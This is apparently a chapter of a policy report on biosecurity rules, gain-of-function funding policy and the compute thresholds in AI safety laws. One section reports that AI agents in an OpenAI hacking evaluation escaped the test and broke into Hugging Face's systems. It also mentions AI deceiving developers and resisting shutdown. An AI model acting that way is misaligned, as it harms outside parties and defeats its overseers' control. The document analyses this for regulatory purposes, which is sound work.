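The attacks came before the 2002 law, so they aren't evidence that it failed, but they show that it is weakest against insiders with clean records. A database check only finds people with a disqualifying past. The National Research Council found no test that could reliably screen out every potential terrorist, and it advised against polygraphs because they would flag too many loyal employees and miss too many real threats. It considered training colleagues to notice and report warning signs more promising.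 The Tier 1 rules now require this kind of reporting and training.

The Council also thought the background check was too rigid. A disqualifying offence barred someone permanently, however long ago it happened, and an appeal could correct only factual errors. The Council wanted appeals to consider the circumstances. The current rules still require officials to refuse anyone in a disqualified category, because the statute requires it.

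Accidents and breaches provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In Senate testimony, Greenberger listed reported incidents of non-compliance, including ones involving anthrax at Fort Detrick, the site of the Army institute, and *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, at Texas A&M University. Such incidents may mean that laboratories ignored the rules, or that the duty to report problems revealed them. To tell which, researchers would need to know the rate of incidents per laboratory and whether it changed after 2002.

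Outsiders can't easily evaluate the licensing programme, because the statute bars agencies from releasing laboratories' reports of thefts, losses and leaks under freedom of information law. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a list of laboratories and their weak points would help a thief. Congress receives an annual summary, and since 2022 the Health Department has also had to describe gaps in safety and security and what it did about them. But the department is still reporting on its own programme. The National Research Council had called for an independent evaluation with its own funding, because policy should not depend on "dueling anecdotes".

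Even a good evaluation would struggle to measure how many attacks the rules prevent. Suppose that without them a terrorist would steal a pathogen from an American laboratory once every 50 years on average. There would still be about a 60 per cent chance of no theft in any given 24-year period, so 24 years without one would be weak evidence that the rules worked. Evaluators could learn more from what they can observe often, such as changes in inspectors' findings, how long approvals take, and whether laboratories detect a staged theft.

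### The list since 2024

As of August 18, 2026, the Health Department had last amended its list on December 17, 2024. The list no longer includes *Brucella*, the bacterium in the Texas A&M incident, so it no longer requires registration under these rules. Nipah virus is now in Tier 1. But the rule requiring an immediate telephone call to the authorities when a diagnostic laboratory identifies a Tier 1 agent names all of them except Nipah, perhaps because officials forgot to update it.

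The Secretary reviews the list every two years, and the next review is due around the end of 2026. These reviews protect researchers better than a general promise of availability because officials have to revisit old decisions. But if the Secretary reviews an agent and does nothing, the controls continue.

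## Review of risky biology experiments and papers

The select agent rules govern who may hold a dangerous virus, but they mostly don't address whether a scientist should make it more dangerous or publish the method. The US government controls such experiments mainly by choosing which ones to fund. A funder can refuse a grant without proving to a court that a ban is necessary, so the law has done little to limit this control. It has expanded from 15 pathogens and toxins in 2012 to, in principle, any microbe that can cause harm under the July 2026 policy.

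### What counts as risky research

Dual-use research of concern is life-science work that scientists can reasonably expect to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to threaten public health, farming or the environment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, wrote this definition in 2007. The word "directly" matters because almost any finding about how germs cause disease could indirectly help someone make a weapon.

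In the general sense, gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, as when scientists alter a bacterium so that it makes insulin. In policy debates, the term usually means experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that this ambiguity complicated American policy for a decade.

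The first federal policy on dual-use research used a list of 15 agents, including the H5N1 bird flu virus, and a list of seven experimental effects, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. A project needed closer review only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed effect. An experiment to make H5N1 spread more easily would qualify, but the same experiment on an unlisted virus would not, nor would an ordinary study of how H5N1 infects chickens. The funding agency then decided whether the project met the policy's general definition of dual-use research of concern, weighed its risks and benefits, and could refuse to fund it. Scientists could check the lists themselves, but the policy missed dangerous experiments on unlisted agents.

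### The ferret experiments

*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reported that the White House issued that policy on March 29, 2012, during a dispute over two studies of H5N1. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin both used US government money to investigate whether mutations could enable it to do so. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they were looking for genetic markers that health agencies could watch for in wild viruses.

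Both teams used ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Fouchier's team engineered mutations into the virus, then passed it repeatedly from sick ferrets to healthy ones until it could travel between them through the air. He announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

American officials asked the advisory board to review the papers, although it had no legal power over them. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. Certain authorised researchers were to receive the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The board worried mainly about deliberate misuse and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and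 bioethics*. Thirty-nine influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

In February, participants at a meeting organised by the World Health Organization recommended publishing both papers in full. In March the board considered revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The majority cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and argued that countries would cooperate against pandemics only if they shared information freely. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would soon help someone misuse the research and that surveillance was too poor to catch a dangerous virus in time.

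### Was redaction necessary?

Withholding the details was necessary only if it would have prevented harm. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that people with bad intentions did not need their paper, because other scientists had already published ways of making similar viruses. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, replies that a paper still saves its readers the time and skill needed to gather and combine scattered information. Judge Warren gave much the same reason for blocking the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. But published instructions don't give readers the skill to follow them, and research on weapons programmes suggests that organisation and management strongly affect whether people can use what they have learned.

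The risk of accidents may be a stronger reason to withhold the method than the risk of terrorism. Every laboratory that repeats the experiment creates another chance for the virus to escape, so withholding it could reduce the danger even if no terrorist ever read the paper. It was uncertain how bad an escape would be. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's altered virus through the air died, and the reported death rate in people was based only on confirmed cases, so the true rate was probably much lower.

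Redacting the papers and giving selected researchers the missing details was also milder than suppressing the papers. The board's chair said that the board did not mean to keep the information from people with a legitimate need for it, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But nobody had a system for deciding who those people were or sending them the details. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, gave this as the reason his journal preferred to publish in full. The group would also have been large, since Fouchier estimated that he could have shared his findings with about 1,000 experts at more than 100 organisations.

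Redaction would therefore have been more restrictive than the board intended, because it would have kept the method from some researchers who needed it, at least until someone built a distribution system. Once 1,000 people had the method, it might not have stayed secret for long. The board had identified a plausible harm, but it had not shown that redaction would work as designed.

### The Dutch export licence

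In April 2012, with *Science* ready to publish, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript outside the European Union. H5N1 was on the EU's dual-use list, so the government treated the manuscript as controlled technology. No European government had previously required a scientist to get a licence before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. The maximum penalty for sending the manuscript without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

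Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no legal means to do so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Export control was the only tool for assessing the paper. In a September 2012 letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications, the government acknowledged that the country had no policy on dual-use research when scientists applied for funding, did the work or published it.

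Fouchier first said he didn't need a licence, but he applied after officials held a closed meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts. The minister approved the export on April 27. The medical centre still took the government to court over the requirement. It relied on the two exemptions in the EU rules, for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain.

The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. It reasoned that non-proliferation was the regulation's first priority, so judges should read the exemptions narrowly. It found that Fouchier's team had gone beyond known methods by identifying the genetic changes that let the virus spread, and it took the journal's interest in the paper as a sign that the findings were new. It also held that the work was not basic research, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and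 that scientists could not decide that question for themselves. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would now need a licence too.

In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam overturned that ruling. It held that Fouchier had no case to bring, because he had applied for a licence and received it, and that the lower court should never have considered the dispute. It did not decide whether the research was basic. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, told Arms Control Law that most people still believed researchers needed a licence. A scientist who wants to settle the question would have to sue before applying for a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

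The licence did little to improve security, because the American board had already endorsed publication and the Dutch minister cited its advice when he approved the export. The requirement did give officials time to consult experts and the power to stop a scientist who wouldn't wait. But it was poorly matched to the danger. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though people around the world could read it within minutes.

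Enemark mainly objects that the regulation let the government only refuse a licence or allow full publication. On grounds of proportionality, he proposes a milder option than refusal, a permit to send the findings to named people. A preliminary permit would let a foreign journal review the paper. If the journal approved it but the government thought open publication too risky, the author would list the experts abroad who needed the findings, and the government would permit the author to send them to those experts. The government would also send the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, to avoid suspicion that it was hiding a weapons programme.

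This last step would hand the method to any member government that secretly wanted a weapon. The permit could therefore slow terrorists and reduce the number of laboratories repeating the work, but it would offer little protection against states. Enemark accepts that recipients might also pass the findings on.

Both the redaction request and the licence came after the virus existed and Fouchier had announced his results. A review before the project was funded could have changed the experiment itself. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent independent commission that could advise scientists throughout a project, but the Dutch government rejected the proposal in October 2014 because it thought its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

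### American funding rules from 2012 to 2025

The United States moved its review to the funding stage. The advisory board had proposed an oversight system in 2007, and according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it was still waiting for an official response when the ferret papers arrived. The 2012 policy would have covered both studies. A companion policy in 2014 set out what universities had to do.

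In 2013 the Health Department added a stricter framework for experiments that would make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Each project had to meet seven criteria. One was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, since preparing for a disease that only a laboratory would create has little benefit. Another was that no safer method could answer the same question. This criterion applies the least-restrictive-means requirement to the scientist rather than the regulator.

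Accidents at federal laboratories led to the next change. In 2014 the laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The accidents showed that even the best laboratories make mistakes, but none had involved such experiments, and the pause did not directly address careless handling.

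An agency could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, so work that was necessary but not urgent had to wait. The pause also had no fixed end date. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and the Health Department did not issue its new framework until December 2017.

| Measure | Research covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 agents combined with seven effects | Funding agency |
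| 2013 framework | Making H5N1, and later H7N9, spread through the air between mammals | Health Department, above the funding agency |
| 2014 pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | White House, with exemptions by heads of agencies |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Health Department, above the funding agency |
| 2024 policy | Dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Funding agency, with higher review for possible pandemic pathogens |
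| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if one of seven outcomes could cause serious harm to society | Funding agency, on the advice of one government-wide review body |

Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the requirement that a virus could plausibly arise in nature. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

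The office missed its early-September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. The delay hurt researchers because the suspensions stayed in force while the government worked on the rules.

### The policy of July 2026

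The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Existing life might have no defence against them.

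Research that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may still be funded after review. The scientist first assesses the project in writing, and the university checks that assessment, using a committee of at least five experts if the project is potentially dangerous. The funding agency then sends potentially dangerous projects to a single independent body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

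The policy drops the list of agents, so a university can no longer rule out most of its biology research by checking which agents it uses. Suppose a scientist wants to learn whether the tuberculosis bacterium could become resistant to a new drug. Resistance is one of the policy's seven outcomes. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so the experiment might not threaten society, but the policy doesn't make clear how serious a threat must be. It also says that benefits such as new medicines "should be weighed" against the harm, but not how much benefit would exempt a project from the ban.

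The policy is unclear even about the research it permits. It allows potentially dangerous research after review, but defines the required safety plan as "not a plan" for carrying out such research. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

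The penalties give scientists a reason to be cautious. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results may lose existing grants and all federal life-science funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that false certifications could also expose universities to claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The policy does not direct reviewers to choose the least restrictive condition that is adequate.

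A safety plan may set conditions on publication, requiring scientists to warn journals before submitting a paper and to manage how they share information. These conditions look like the kind of intermediate control that Directive 189 was meant to exclude.

The 2025 suspensions remain in force until agencies issue guidance and the review system exists. The new body was due by October 18, 2026, 90 days after July 20. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so some projects could remain suspended until January 2027. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

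### Evidence that scientists are giving up research

虎嗅网 reports that some of the suspended projects concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen, which suggests that the order reached beyond likely pandemic pathogens. These suspensions were government decisions rather than a chilling effect, for which the evidence is weaker.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the new policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, written before the policy came out, argues that cautious oversight and public hostility since the COVID-19 pandemic were already deterring scientists from studying altered flu viruses. Both claims come from people who know the field, but neither is supported by a count of abandoned projects, and public hostility could deter scientists even if the rules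 were light.

The 2026 policy will produce some useful numbers. Agencies must keep records of what scientists certify, and the review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but neither will include proposals that scientists never wrote.

### The case for outside review

People who want stronger control argue that scientists, universities and funders are too close to the research to judge it. Publication in a leading journal helps a scientist's career, and an agency may not want to admit that a project it paid for was a mistake. The H5N1 case supports their argument. NIH funded Fouchier's work, and his laboratory met the safety rules. He had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and he believed that his experiment complied with the code. Serious argument about misuse began only after he had made the virus.

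The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would take the decision away from funders and create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board with binding power over federal funding for high-risk research, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*. The president would appoint the board's eight members and the Senate would confirm them, supporters write in the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. A Senate committee advanced the bill in July 2025, but the full Senate had still not voted on it in June 2026, and the House had not passed its version by April 2026.

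The review body in the July 2026 policy is weaker. Funding agencies set it up, its members may include government officials, and it only makes recommendations. Each year it can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists certify that their work is not dangerous, which is a real check on self-review. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The H5N1 case is more useful for showing the gap than for deciding who should choose the members, since presidential appointees may be independent of scientists but not of politics.

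Neither approach fully covers private research. The 2026 policy requires universities that take federal money to report dangerous work they do with other funds, but it only encourages wholly private laboratories to follow the same procedures. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

### Restricting a few biological datasets

The July 2026 policy does not cover most computer-based biology, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* highlights this part of the policy.

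Proposals from 2026 would act earlier, by restricting some of the data used to train such models. Under this tiered access, anyone could download most biological data, but only approved researchers could get the few datasets that would add most to a model's dangerous capabilities. Measurements of which mutations help a virus spread between mammals would be an obvious candidate for restriction, because they link a genetic change to a dangerous effect, which a genome sequence alone does not.

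Such a rule would interfere with far less research than a ban on a whole class of experiments or models. It would do little about data already in print, such as the ferret results, and it would need a quick and fair way to get restricted information to scientists who need it, which journal editors lacked in 2012. But it would be easier to test whether the rule is necessary than whether redaction is. Under secure conditions, a developer could train one model with a dataset and another without it, then measure how much the dataset adds to the dangerous capability. If the two models performed equally well, there would be no security reason to restrict the data.

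## Which AI developers and activities the rules cover

Most AI safety laws protect ordinary research by covering only developers that use a very large amount of computation to train a model. They often reserve the heavier duties for developers that also earn or spend a great deal of money. An AI laboratory can usually work out whether a law applies with simple arithmetic, whereas the July 2026 biology policy requires scientists to judge how dangerous their own projects are. These size limits leave almost all university research unregulated, but they are a less reliable guide to danger, because capable models keep getting cheaper to train and a developer can cause harm with a model it is still testing.

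### Where the laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. The lower one comes from European Commission guidelines of July 2025, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Its developer must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can put a model trained with less compute in the same category if it is equally capable.

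American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. California's SB 53 requires anyone who trains a model above this threshold to publish a report when releasing it. Only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Later amendments replaced this spending floor with California's revenue test. Illinois's SB 315 is closely related but adds annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

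The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also starts at 10^26 FLOP and has three tiers. Every developer above that threshold would have to publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about critical safety incidents. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly outside audit and register. "Very large" ones would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

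| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Money test for heavier duties | Research exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, with more duties above 10^25 | None | Models built only for science, and most work before release |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year, after amendment | Academic research at accredited universities, in the 2025 text |
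| FRONTIER Act bill | 10^26 FLOP | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; for the top tier, above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | None in its definitions |

Officials have different powers to change these thresholds. The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold. California's technology department recommends threshold changes to the state legislature. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them every two years and set them at the level "best calculated" to include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others.

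That instruction resembles a minimum-necessary standard, applied to who is regulated rather than how heavily. But the Under Secretary could use regulation only to exclude harmless developers that a threshold covered. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous developers that the threshold missed. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower a compute threshold.

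According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the same 10^26 threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a broader or narrower definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

### What the research exemptions say

The EU has the broadest exemptions. Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion applies to companies as well as universities. "Sole" narrows it, much as "solely" does in Britain's export guidance, so a laboratory that also hopes to sell its model can't rely on it.

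Article 2(8) is a broader exclusion that covers any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, whoever does it and for whatever purpose. The main exception is testing in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulation.

Article 53(2) exempts a developer from writing the technical documentation and supplying information to businesses if anyone may freely use, modify and share its model, and the model's weights and design are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

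Under the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act, an accredited college or university was not a "large developer" to the extent that it was doing academic research. This exemption is easy to understand, but because it depends on the type of institution, it does not cover independent researchers or non-profit laboratories doing the same work.

California's law has no such exemption, and a private university with a hospital can easily exceed its $500 million revenue threshold. If that university ever trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would face the same duties as a large AI company. The FRONTIER Act bill handles this better because its heavier tiers apply only to developers that also spend at least $1 billion on AI. A rich university that trained one frontier model for less would have only the basic reporting duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill mentions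 no university exemption either.

Both the California law and the federal bill protect one kind of research, the evaluation of models by outsiders. A developer that gives outsiders access to a model mainly so they can evaluate it has not "deployed" the model, so it doesn't have to publish a release report before giving them access.

### A university's training run

Suppose a university trains a language model on 500 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the program uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is:

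500 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about one sixty-fourth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the university would need almost 16 years to reach on the same chips. California's and New York's laws don't cover the project, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't either. Illinois's law is also aimed at the most powerful models, so it's very unlikely to apply.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require some developers to be able to shut their systems down, would not cover the university's training run either. It would apply only if training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The university's run takes 1.08 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.2 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The price would have to be over $90 per chip-hour for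 the run to reach the threshold.

The university's duties under the EU rules depend on what it does with the model. The run is about 16 times the 10^23 threshold, so the Commission would probably regard the model as general-purpose, but it is well below 10^25. If the university only studies the model and publishes a paper, the research exemptions apply. If it posts the weights publicly, it may need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. Even these duties depend on whether the release is part of a commercial activity, which is doubtful if the university is only sharing its work with other scientists. If it sells access to the model, all four general-purpose duties apply.

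Many academics instead adapt an open-weight model that a company has trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The FRONTIER Act bill is less clear. It counts the original training run when determining whether an adapted model is a frontier model, so a small change to a very large open model could produce a new frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a model using the threshold amount of compute, which suggests that a university making a small change wouldn't qualify. One more sentence in the bill could clarify this and remove a reason for academics to avoid the largest open models.

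### Capable small models and harmless large ones

The amount of compute used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented its V3 model as comparable to leading closed models. According to its technical report, V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only twice the university's run, and below both the American threshold and the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

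Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose the amount they need halves every eight months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models between 2012 and 2023. After four years, or six halvings, the university could use its 500 chips to train a model that performs as well as a 10^26 FLOP model does now. No American threshold would apply to that model, and the FRONTIER Act would not allow officials to lower the threshold it sets.

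A developer can shorten the process through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Specialised models are another gap. The FRONTIER Act bill covers only models "designed for generality of output", which excludes a model that designs proteins, even though it may be useful for making a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump rescinded the order.

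Thresholds can also catch models that pose little danger. A company might use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that translates well but is no help with weapons or hacking. In the lowest tier of the federal bill, a report on the model would add little to the training cost, which would be about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Covering such a model matters more in the higher tiers, where audits and assessments take up staff time.

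Lowering the thresholds would reduce the first problem but make the second much worse. An American law with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover the university's run, along with many others that pose no unusual danger. The newly covered laboratories would also be the least able to afford lawyers and auditors.

Rules can also define coverage by what a model can do, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar does. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the model down. These abilities are more directly related to the danger than a count of operations is. But a developer may not know whether a model has them until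 after training, and many ordinary coding tools could meet the criterion of speeding up AI research. With a compute threshold, researchers know before they start whether the law applies, which makes a chilling effect less likely.

### Covering companies instead of models

The alternative is to regulate companies based on their size and examine all their risky activities. Many of the risks come from how a company operates rather than from a single model. For example, weak computer security could expose all of a company's models, and a company can run thousands of copies of an unreleased model on one problem. Spending also distinguishes large companies from universities, so regulators would not have to define research. This approach would still work if more efficient training made compute a poor measure of capability, as long as the biggest spenders still produced the most capable models.

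That assumption is the weak point of the approach, because a small company that discovered a much more efficient method could build a dangerous model without reaching any spending threshold. Revenue is a worse measure than spending, because a laboratory with no product has no sales. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a developer counts as large only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a start-up that spent $2 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if its models were the most dangerous in the country.

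The AI company Anthropic has proposed a framework that would cover a developer of very large models if either its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The start-up would be covered if it spent its $2 billion within a year. Accepting either test seems a better way to cover dangerous development, and it would still leave out almost every university.

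Both proposals require the developer to have already trained a very large model, so neither is a pure company test. The FRONTIER Act's safety framework applies only to a company's frontier models, so it would not cover a large company's small but dangerous biology model.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI described the test as an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The breach began inside this test, which used a model OpenAI had not released.

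The incident shows that a developer can harm outsiders before it releases anything. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The task and the agents' access to outside computers also mattered, but a training-compute threshold doesn't account for either.

The existing rules would treat the incident differently. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes testing before release, except in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended to run the test in a closed environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion still applied after the agents got out. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from "development", and the two provisions are hard to reconcile for a model that hasn't reached the market.

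California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that part of the law would not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. A separate category of incident covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

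The proposed FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if it happened during internal use. In a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office when the bill came out, Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, would probably not have covered it. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which means outside deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Developers should be free to look for harmless failures without filing a report each time, but the exclusion makes much less sense once a test has damaged someone else's computers.

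These facts are a strong reason not to exempt all AI research and development, but they give little support for regulating all of it. The danger came from a capable model, a task that involved hacking and a route to outside computers. A professor who trains a small model to study how it learns creates none of these conditions. A narrower exemption could leave such work unregulated while the rules still cover tests in which a powerful model might reach other people's systems.

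The American laws also leave a gap because they apply mainly to whoever trained the model. A university security group that gave hacking tasks to agents built on a commercial model would be subject to ordinary computer-crime law but to none of the frontier-model duties. Covering that group would require regulating the experiment itself, which is a much larger step than regulating frontier developers.

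Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested on November 30 that companies should have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has been in the House since July 23. Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a November hearing and that the bill might be part of a package ready for a December vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

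The midterm elections of November 3 changed those plans. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will take control of both in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would extend the bill further into research inside companies by requiring disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

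She would also have it override only weaker state laws, whereas the July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Under her version, developers might have to check several coverage tests instead of one. She had not published its full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

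The Senate has made less progress. In September, negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said a committee could now consider a bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He has since said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

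The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Members can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and must restart the committee process. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before the deadline. Others are preparing for the next Congress, including the three House members whose plans appear in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

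Democratic majorities won't be enough to make a law if President Trump vetoes it. In September he dismissed calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. For now, the binding American thresholds are in state law, and New York's take effect on January 1, two days before the bills in Congress expire.

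## Government orders to halt or restrict an AI model

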